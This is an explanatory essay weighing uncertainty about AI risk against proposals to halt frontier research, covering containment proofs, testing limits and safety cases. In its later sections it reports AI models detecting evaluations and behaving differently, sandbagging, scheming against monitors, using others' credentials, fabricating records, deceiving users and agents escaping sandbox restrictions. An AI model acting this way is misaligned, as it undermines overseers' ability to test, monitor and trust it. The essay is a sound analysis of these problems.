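# Uncertainty about AI Risk and the Case for Halting Research

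## What does it mean to be certain about AI risk, and what would a halt stop?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to build computer systems that can do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as writing programs, reading medical scans or planning experiments. Some scientists and politicians want governments to stop part of that research because they fear the resulting systems could escape human control or give dangerous people new powers. Others want it to continue because they expect it to bring cures, wealth and security. Governments have to choose without proof that more advanced AI will harm human interests or that it will leave them unharmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while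 one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models rather than writing them rule by rule. During training, computers adjust a vast set of numbers until the model does well on its tasks, and the developers then test what it can do. Superintelligence, by contrast, is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

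The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (WPXI) that by early December 2026 frontier models were solving complex, multistep problems on their own and had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. A month earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that models from Anthropic, a leading developer, were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself, according to Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026). Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November. In an exit poll cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily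 on their choice. Several bills to restrain frontier AI are now before Congress, but President Trump has resisted binding rules and prefers that the companies police themselves.

### Kinds of uncertainty

"We can't be sure" can describe several different situations. John Maynard Keynes pointed out in 1937 that a gambler at a roulette wheel can calculate the odds, while someone guessing what copper will cost in twenty years has no basis for calculating them. The economist Frank Knight had made much the same distinction in 1921, and uncertainty that can't be measured is now called Knightian uncertainty. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) applies the distinction to regulators and adds an intermediate case, bounded uncertainty.

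| State of knowledge | What one knows | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The outcome | A dropped glass will fall | A developer that publishes a model's files cannot call back every copy |
| Risk | The possible outcomes and the probability of each | A bet at roulette | The error rate of a scan-reading program that doctors have checked on thousands of similar scans |
| Bounded uncertainty | The possible outcomes, and a range that contains the probability | Rain tomorrow, with a chance between 10% and 40% | Human extinction through AI, if the evidence confines its chance to between 10% and 20% |
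| Knightian uncertainty | The possible outcomes, but no probabilities | The price of copper in twenty years | Horrific harm from AI within fifty years, if no evidence favors one figure over another |
| Ignorance | Not even the possible outcomes | A house buyer who has never heard of asbestos cannot list it among the possible faults | Effects of a superintelligence that no human has thought of |

The rain example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also notes that some decision theorists use "ignorance" differently, for any case without information about probabilities, even when they can name every outcome. The fifty-year question is Sunstein's. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports the 10% to 20% range as an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist.

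The categories have no sharp borders. If a hospital buys a different scanner, the program's old error rate may no longer hold, leaving the doctors with a range or a guess instead of a number. Sunstein treats the middle of the table as a continuum. A probability between 1.99% and 2% is practically known, while one between 1% and 99% is hardly better than no information.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, holds that fair dice and coins are the only clear cases of known probabilities, so almost every real decision is made under uncertainty. Sunstein calls pure Knightian uncertainty "pretty rare". They disagree less than they seem to, because they define uncertainty differently. Hansson counts a decision as uncertain whenever exact probabilities are missing, while Sunstein means cases where nobody can give even a range. Sunstein thinks regulators can usually say something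 like "above 1% but below 5%".

Some economists reject the distinction. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs still face dangers whose odds they do not know. He also imagines an urn of blue and green balls in unknown proportion. A player who bets on blue may reveal a hunch, but the bet gives no information about the actual proportion.

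Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% bounds the risk from AI only if evidence rules out figures outside that range, and nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Others who follow the field don't accept the range. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quotes, denies that superintelligence is coming at all. Sunstein lists three sources of uncertainty: an event may have no precedent, the parts of a system may interact in ways nobody can predict, and the relevant factors may be too many to identify. All three plausibly apply to AI.

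Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the race to superintelligence to Russian roulette, as WPXI reports. But a player of Russian roulette knows the odds, and AI developers do not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to the picture of "grim cosmic dice" for a different reason: the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei has an obvious interest in arguing for careful development, but it is still true that an estimate of the probability of catastrophe is of little use for choosing between policies unless it specifies which policy it assumes.

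A government can sometimes make a sound decision without knowing the probabilities. In an example of Sunstein's, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth having wherever in that range the truth falls. By the same reasoning, it is a mistake to ban a technology whose costs are $500 million and whose benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. It works in these cases because the benefits exceed the costs across the whole range. It fails when the possible harms run from nothing to human extinction and the possible benefits run from nothing to trillions of dollars. The AI dispute looks much more like that, which is why people turn to special rules such as maximin (choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad) or a precautionary principle.

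Research may also reduce uncertainty, turning ignorance into Knightian uncertainty and that into risk. Sunstein notes that this can be a reason to delay a decision until more is known, though delay has drawbacks too. He is writing about regulators delaying a rule, whereas supporters of a halt want to delay the technology. "Wait until we know more" could support either position, so anyone who uses the phrase still has to explain whether the rule or the technology should wait.

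### Three senses of "certain"

In its strictest sense, certainty means logical proof, as in a theorem of arithmetic, where the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Scientists usually use the word in a weaker sense, for a claim that repeated tests support so strongly that informed people have stopped seriously doubting it, although a new observation could still overturn it. People also often call themselves certain when they merely have enough assurance to act. Descartes called this moral certainty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him describing it as certainty "sufficient to regulate our behaviour", even where doubt remains possible in principle.

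Safety regulators normally require only enough assurance to act. If they required logical proof of safety, they could not approve any airliner or drug. An aviation authority certifies an airliner when tests and analyses show that a disastrous failure is very improbable. A medicines regulator approves a drug with known side effects if trials indicate that the benefits outweigh them for the patients concerned.

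The fact that no one can prove AI safe does little to support a halt, because the same is true of every technology. A supporter of a halt needs the stronger claim that the evidence falls short of what a reasonable person would want before acting. An opponent who will accept no restriction until someone proves that catastrophe is coming has the same problem. Developers speak of sufficient assurance. Amodei concedes that nobody can reduce risks "to precisely zero" but thinks that the right choices can make them very small. OpenAI proposed in November that AI should pass successive thresholds of capability only after a showing that "sufficient safeguards" are in place, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Applying this standard depends on deciding what counts as sufficient.

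How much assurance suffices depends on the stakes. People need more of it before boarding a new type of aircraft than before trying a new restaurant. Two people can read the evidence about AI the same way and still disagree about a halt, because one of them wants more assurance before relying on it. Regulators can ground aircraft or withdraw a drug after the first accidents and learn from them, but this may not be possible with AI.

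### Which interests are at stake

Three human interests recur in the debate: survival, control over the institutions that govern people's lives, and livelihoods. AI could damage them in several ways, including misalignment and misuse. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as breaking into computers or designing a pathogen. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named loss of control, misuse, and serious economic disruption, which could happen without either of the other two. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, worries about humans losing control of the future to AI, and also about power concentrating in a single person or company, which could happen even with perfectly obedient systems. Common Dreams points out that governments and companies can already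 use AI for mass surveillance and for manipulating opinion, without superintelligence.

The evidence is strongest for the harms that are easiest to recover from. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades the main dangers by evidence and severity, finds many incidents of criminal misuse, a rapid increase in their number, and strong evidence of AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks. These harms are real, but courts can punish fraud, firms can repair their computers, and governments can support people who lose their jobs. Society could not recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control over government. The debate over a halt mainly concerns such irreversible outcomes. Nobody can have a track record for them, because a society that had suffered one would no longer exist or would not be free to learn from it.

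### What a halt could stop

In this debate, a halt stops a defined kind of AI research or training with no fixed end date, while a pause stops it for a fixed period or until a stated condition is met. Campaigners don't always distinguish the two. A group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in December for what WPXI called "halting all frontier AI development", but its director describes the aim as a pause to give Congress time to write good laws.

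The broadest halt would stop all AI research, including work on spam filters, programs that read X-rays, and ways to make AI safer. Even the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, does not go that far.

A narrower halt would cover the training of frontier models. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants developers to stop training new ones immediately and the United States to negotiate a matching deal with China. The Sanders–Casar bill includes such a pause. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations (single calculations) and last until a federal safety and review process is running. People could still use and study smaller models.

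A government could also allow most AI training but forbid research aimed at superintelligence. The same bill would do this permanently, and its reach depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a summary of the bill counts as superintelligence any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

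Deployment, the use of a finished model, is a separate target for regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals in Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, with government evaluators testing models before developers use them even inside their own companies. It would also let a federal body limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a speed limit is neither a halt nor a pause, and Amodei also wants speed limits, although he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

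Sanders also asks for a national moratorium on data centers. A moratorium could slow AI research, but voters' support for local restrictions is poor evidence that they want to halt the research. Landes reports that about 33 local measures restricting data centers passed in the November elections, and that voters were mainly concerned about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

An argument for stopping one of these activities may give no reason to stop another. If criminals use a newly released model to break into hospital computers, that is a good reason to withdraw the model from the market, and perhaps to require approval before the next release, but not to forbid training the next model in a guarded laboratory. If a model breaks out while its developers are still testing it, as MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's did in July 2026, a ban on release would come too late, and the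 danger is a reason to stop training and testing.

The Sanders–Casar bill has run into this problem. Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that the bill would also outlaw any system with a "precursor" trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the first trait on its list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors themselves have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. On that reading, a ban justified by a future machine beyond human control would make current products illegal. The sponsors could reasonably answer that a ban that takes effect only once superintelligence exists is worthless, so the law has to apply earlier. But then they need evidence that the listed traits lead to something uncontrollable and that no milder rule would stop the progression in time.

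## Can anyone show that an advanced AI system is safe?

Engineers have two basic ways of showing that a machine is safe. They can prove from its design that it cannot do a particular harmful thing, or they can test it and see how often it fails. For something as complicated as an airliner, they do both and then argue in writing that the results provide enough assurance. AI developers have started to copy this practice, with much less success so far.

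### What mathematicians have proved impossible

In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no general method can settle certain yes-or-no questions about computer programs. The best known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop when run on a given input. Running the program and waiting doesn't settle the question, because a program that hasn't stopped after a year may still stop later.

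Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker is wrong about Contrary. A checker that is right about every program therefore can't exist, and computer scientists call the problem undecidable.

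In 1953, H. G. Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of a program's behavior, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For example, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one password. The result does not cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to harm. It generously assumes that someone has already defined harm to humans in a precise programming language. Suppose there is also a checker, Harm, that always determines correctly whether running a given program on a given input will harm anyone. Take any program T, sealed off from the world so that it can't hurt anybody by itself, and build a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something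 harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T halts, so a correct verdict from Harm would reveal whether T halts. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude from this that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program a general-purpose computer can, so the theorem applies to it.

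The proof is sound, but it supports much less than the title suggests. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey that is very pessimistic about containment, notes that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs". Every checker fails on some program, but the program a developer wants to run may not be one of those. For example, a competent programmer can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless.

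The paper's own example is the busy beaver, a very simple idealized computer that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best known machine with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the best known machine was the busy beaver. So people can sometimes solve a particular case of an undecidable problem, but this one took decades, and a frontier model is far more complicated than a machine with five states.

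The argument has another gap, because its definition of containment requires a checker that blocks every harmful program and permits every harmless one. A more cautious checker could label each program safe, harmful or uncertain, and its operators could run only those labeled safe. Nothing in Turing's or Rice's work rules that out. Such a checker would block some harmless programs, and a bad one would block nearly all of them, but this would make it less useful, not less safe. The practical problem is to build one that permits enough useful programs.

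Undecidability applies to phone apps as much as to AI. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without proof that none will start a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes that none will. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but they acknowledge that computability theory can't settle the question.

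It is hard to show that today's language models are safe because training doesn't give developers a design they could check step by step. Whether a model will halt is not in doubt, since it produces text one fragment at a time up to a set limit.

### Building a system so that it can be proved safe

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, already works in some fields. Alfonseca and colleagues give train scheduling as an example. But they point out that the available techniques cover only highly restricted programs and inputs, and they think the techniques are therefore useless for a superintelligence, whose input is the state of the world.

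David Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they describe a family of approaches in which the developer designs the system from the start to have a quantitative safety guarantee. Each approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions. A safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee may be a full proof or something weaker, such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

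For an AI system that steers robots around a warehouse, the world model might contain the floor plan, the robots' braking distances and the top speed at which people move. The specification might be that no robot going faster than walking pace comes within a meter of a person. The verifier would have to show that the controller's commands satisfy this rule for every combination of positions and movements that the world model allows.

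Nobody has an exact model of the world, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a safety proof doesn't need one. The model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and it can use pessimistic assumptions where the truth is uncertain. If the warehouse model assumes that people can run at up to 50 kilometers an hour, a proof based on that assumption also holds for real people, who are slower.

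This reply works only for things that are in the model, because a modeler can't make pessimistic assumptions about what the model leaves out. If a model of a warehouse omits the shelves, the proof can be valid and a falling pallet can still hurt someone. Engineers can probably list most of what matters in a warehouse. But a general-purpose assistant that writes software, advises patients and talks with millions of people has an environment that includes markets, other AI systems and human beliefs, and nobody has equations for these that are both reliable and precise enough to use. Assuming the worst about all of them would rule out nearly every useful action.

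Writing the specification is at least as hard. "Harm to humans" has no agreed mathematical meaning, and people disagree about what it means in ordinary language too. For example, they could disagree about whether a system harms patients if it recommends a drug that cures most of them and kills a few, or whether it harms the workers whose jobs it takes over. A system may also satisfy a crude specification in a horrible way. Alfonseca and colleagues recall a story that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used to warn about machines that follow instructions literally. A man wishes on a magic monkey's paw for 200 pounds and receives the money as compensation after a factory machine kills his son. A verifier that checked only whether "the man receives 200 pounds" would have approved this outcome.

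Developers could avoid defining harm in general by proving something narrower, for example that a program never writes outside its own part of the computer's memory, or that a controller keeps a power grid within set limits. Such proofs are useful, and AI that is good at mathematics should make them easier to produce. But they would not show that a general-purpose model is safe, which developers judge mostly through tests and observation.

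### How much can testing establish?

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) concedes that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter. Testers have to generalize from a sample, and statistics limits what they can infer even when everything goes well.

Suppose a model fails on some fraction p of tasks, and testers draw n tasks independently from the same mix that users will bring. The probability that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. If it does pass all of them, how large could p still be? By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

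(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. After 300 trials without a failure, this bound is 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate would have about a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 trials.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
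|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If the model fails once in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need about 4.7 million trials in total to make the same claim. If each trial is an hour of work, three million trials would keep a thousand copies of the model busy for about four months, which is expensive but feasible for a large company.

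Testing alone can't show that an advanced AI system is safe from catastrophic failure, because it would take too many trials. Suppose one failure would be irreversible, and society will accept at most a 1% chance of it over a billion uses. The failure rate per use then has to stay below about one in 100 billion, and testers would need around 300 billion trials without a failure to show that it does.

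The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers learn little more from three million slight variations on ten scenarios than from the ten scenarios themselves. The bound also does not cover any kind of situation that never comes up in the tests. If one real task in a thousand involves such a situation, the model could pass all three million trials and still fail on every one of those tasks. Its overall failure rate would then be about one in a thousand, a thousand times the supposed ceiling, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

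*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, lists poor coverage and unrepresentative tasks among the reasons why test results may not match a model's behavior in real use. It proposes taking real conversations, with users' identities removed, and having the new model continue them from the same point. This makes the tests more like real use, but it can't supply situations that users have never brought to a model. OpenAI's post adds that some failures are too rare to turn up in normal traffic or too serious to risk there. The paper's third reason is that models sometimes infer that they are being tested.

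### Models that recognize tests

A language model may respond differently when something in its input suggests a test, unlike an aircraft wing, which bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) traces the first report to 2024, when Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus wrote during a task that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to see if it was paying attention.

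Needham and colleagues made the first large measurement a year later. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. The models also labeled too many transcripts as tests.

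*EvalDetectBench* measures whether models can recognize a test when asked. It doesn't measure whether they consider this unprompted and act on it, because methods for measuring that are still immature. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), that awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. Covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers suppressed this awareness and rarer when they induced it, which suggests that a model looks safer in a test than it is.

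A more recent study found the reverse. On November 3, 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a comparison of whether six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymized records of Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This was even though their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

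Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to the models often guessing wrong about what the test was for. The model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because a warning then looks like something to ignore. They caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

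The two findings are compatible, since they concern different models and different behavior. Together they mean that testers don't know in advance whether recognizing a test will make a model look better or worse, so they can't simply treat every score as too favorable. In the OpenAI study, however, models that scored higher in the test also tended to do better in real use, so a test can apparently still rank models even when it gets their actual failure rates badly wrong.

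Looking inside the models may eventually help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier, trained on the internal activity of six models, could tell test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same kind of scale. So the distinction is present inside the model even when its text doesn't mention a test. The paper also notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

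Anthropic also worries that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. In its 2026 Risk Report, summarized in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company acknowledges that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. It is making its tests more realistic, but it doesn't want to depend on them and intends to keep up other lines of argument. Infobae notes in the same report that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates frontier models in Britain, has warned legislators. OpenAI expects test recognition to become a bigger problem, because a test environment that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

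Tests are still good at finding faults. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model deceived users more than its predecessor had and took unauthorized actions in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI has also used AI agents to search for failures in its models, with the agents changing the task after each attempt. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a job and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. One such finding disproves the claim that a model never does this, but even a thousand searches that found nothing would not prove the claim.

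### Safety cases

Since no single method is enough, developers have turned to the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

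The writer of a safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, such as that a new model will not cause a catastrophe while employees use it for programming on a closed network. The writer then breaks the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Reviewers attack the weak points, and the writer has to answer their objections or narrow the claim. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types.

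The simplest argument for safety is inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This argument works well for weak models but becomes less convincing as models improve. It also depends on tests of ability, which a model could undermine by deliberately underperforming. The second argument is control, where the model might try to do harm but barriers and monitors would stop it. The third is trustworthiness, meaning that the model could do harm but would not. For much more powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues add a fourth, deference to AI advisers that have earned credibility. This creates a regress, because someone still has to make the case that the advisers are safe.

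Combining safety arguments can mislead. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one task in 1,000, and a monitor misses one task in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected attempt in 100,000 tasks, but that is correct only if misses are no more common among dangerous attempts than elsewhere. If the model makes such attempts precisely when the monitor is likely to miss them, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Engineers can often assume that a cracked pipe and a faulty alarm are unrelated. But a model may respond to signs of being watched, so the writer of the safety case has to show that the model's dangerous attempts and the monitor's misses are unrelated.

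Apollo Research addressed this kind of problem in *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), written with researchers from the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. Scheming is when a misaligned AI system hides its abilities and aims. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) noted in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which are part of the evidence such a safety case would need.

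The most detailed statement by a developer is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026. OpenAI published it two months after discovering that its own agents were behind an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and days after pausing training of its most capable models. The company now holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". It admits that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

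The guidelines mostly describe good practice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of them: developers should stop rewarding models for cheating on tasks, keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, track whether models recognize tests, and block runs that reach set thresholds for this. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from a Chinese technology site, adds that several senior managers, each with a veto, should review every safety case, and that training should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time.

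These rules are sensible, and thezvi, who is often harsh about the company, thinks full adoption would be a great improvement but doubts it would be enough. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, and the managers who hold the veto are employees of the company that wants the model. A safety case reviewed only by its author's colleagues is weaker evidence than one that outsiders have tried and failed to refute. The discussion of precautionary principles covers who should carry the burden of proof.

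By November OpenAI was reporting that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains how the company divides the work among its safeguards and acknowledges that alignment is the weakest: "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI can't yet make the argument from trustworthiness for a model in training, so it makes the argument from control. It keeps such models off the live internet, isolates their computers and has other AI systems monitor them. The monitors work best when a model's written reasoning reveals what it is about to do, but models' reasoning may stop revealing this. The first of the capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed later in the month concerns whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve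 human control* (2026).

### Which claims have support now

How much assurance a developer can offer depends on the claim. A developer can be close to mathematically certain that a small program meets a precise specification. For a finished model on familiar tasks, a developer with plenty of data from real use can estimate how often common failures occur and say with some confidence whether the model is better or worse than the last one. Doctors and programmers who use such a model can check its work, so moderate assurance may be enough for them.

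Claims about containment have weaker support. OpenAI continuously has its strongest models attack its training environment to see whether they can reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. If they fail, that is evidence about those models and that environment. It is less clear how far that evidence applies to the next model, since the company's agents have got past its barriers more than once this year. In September, according to thezvi's account, one got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The consequences were trivial, but the designers presumably expected the restrictions to hold.

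Nobody can currently give comparable assurance that a frontier model will behave well in situations unlike any it has encountered, or that it will never do something both rare and catastrophic. There is even less evidence about models that don't exist yet. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, points out that the safety of future superintelligent systems can't be tested empirically because there is nothing to test. He uses this to explain why it is more reasonable to doubt the danger of future systems than of present ones, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that future systems will be safe. OpenAI similarly concedes that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next.

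A developer that asks permission to train a much more capable model can show how it will guard the model, how it will watch for trouble and who can stop the run. It can't show how the model will behave, because it finds that out by training the model. Until then, regulators who want to know how likely a disaster is have to rely on expert judgment, and the experts' estimates are very far apart.

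## Should governments wait until experts agree on the danger?

AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016, asked the questions for its newest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the answers until September 2026. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or a permanent, severe weakening of humanity. Their median answer was 10% and their mean was 18%, presumably because a minority gave very high figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that the 2023 round covered 2,778 researchers. Half of the respondents in that round put the probability at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

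The median may have risen because researchers became more worried, or because different people replied. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in the newer survey. If half of them answered 10% or more, they make up about 5% of everyone contacted, and the share of the whole group who would give that answer could in principle be anything from 5% to 95%. Neither extreme is likely. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which responds to critics of the method, attributes the survey's poor reputation among some of them to misunderstandings. But nobody knows how well the people who replied represent the field.

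People also misreport what the survey asked. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes the wording of an earlier round, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against superintelligence, described the result as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But a researcher who was sure that humanity would survive, and saw a 10% chance of permanent disempowerment, would have given the same answer.

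The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asks more precise questions. In a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked its expert panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for two different worlds. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians:

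| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a fivefold increase in danger, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is about twelvefold. So two experts who agree about how dangerous each world is may still give very different overall figures, because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The 10% in the last row also measures something different from the 10% in the AI Impacts survey, since a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors.

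There is much more agreement about smaller disasters. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years if business continues as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough computer failure could qualify without killing anyone.

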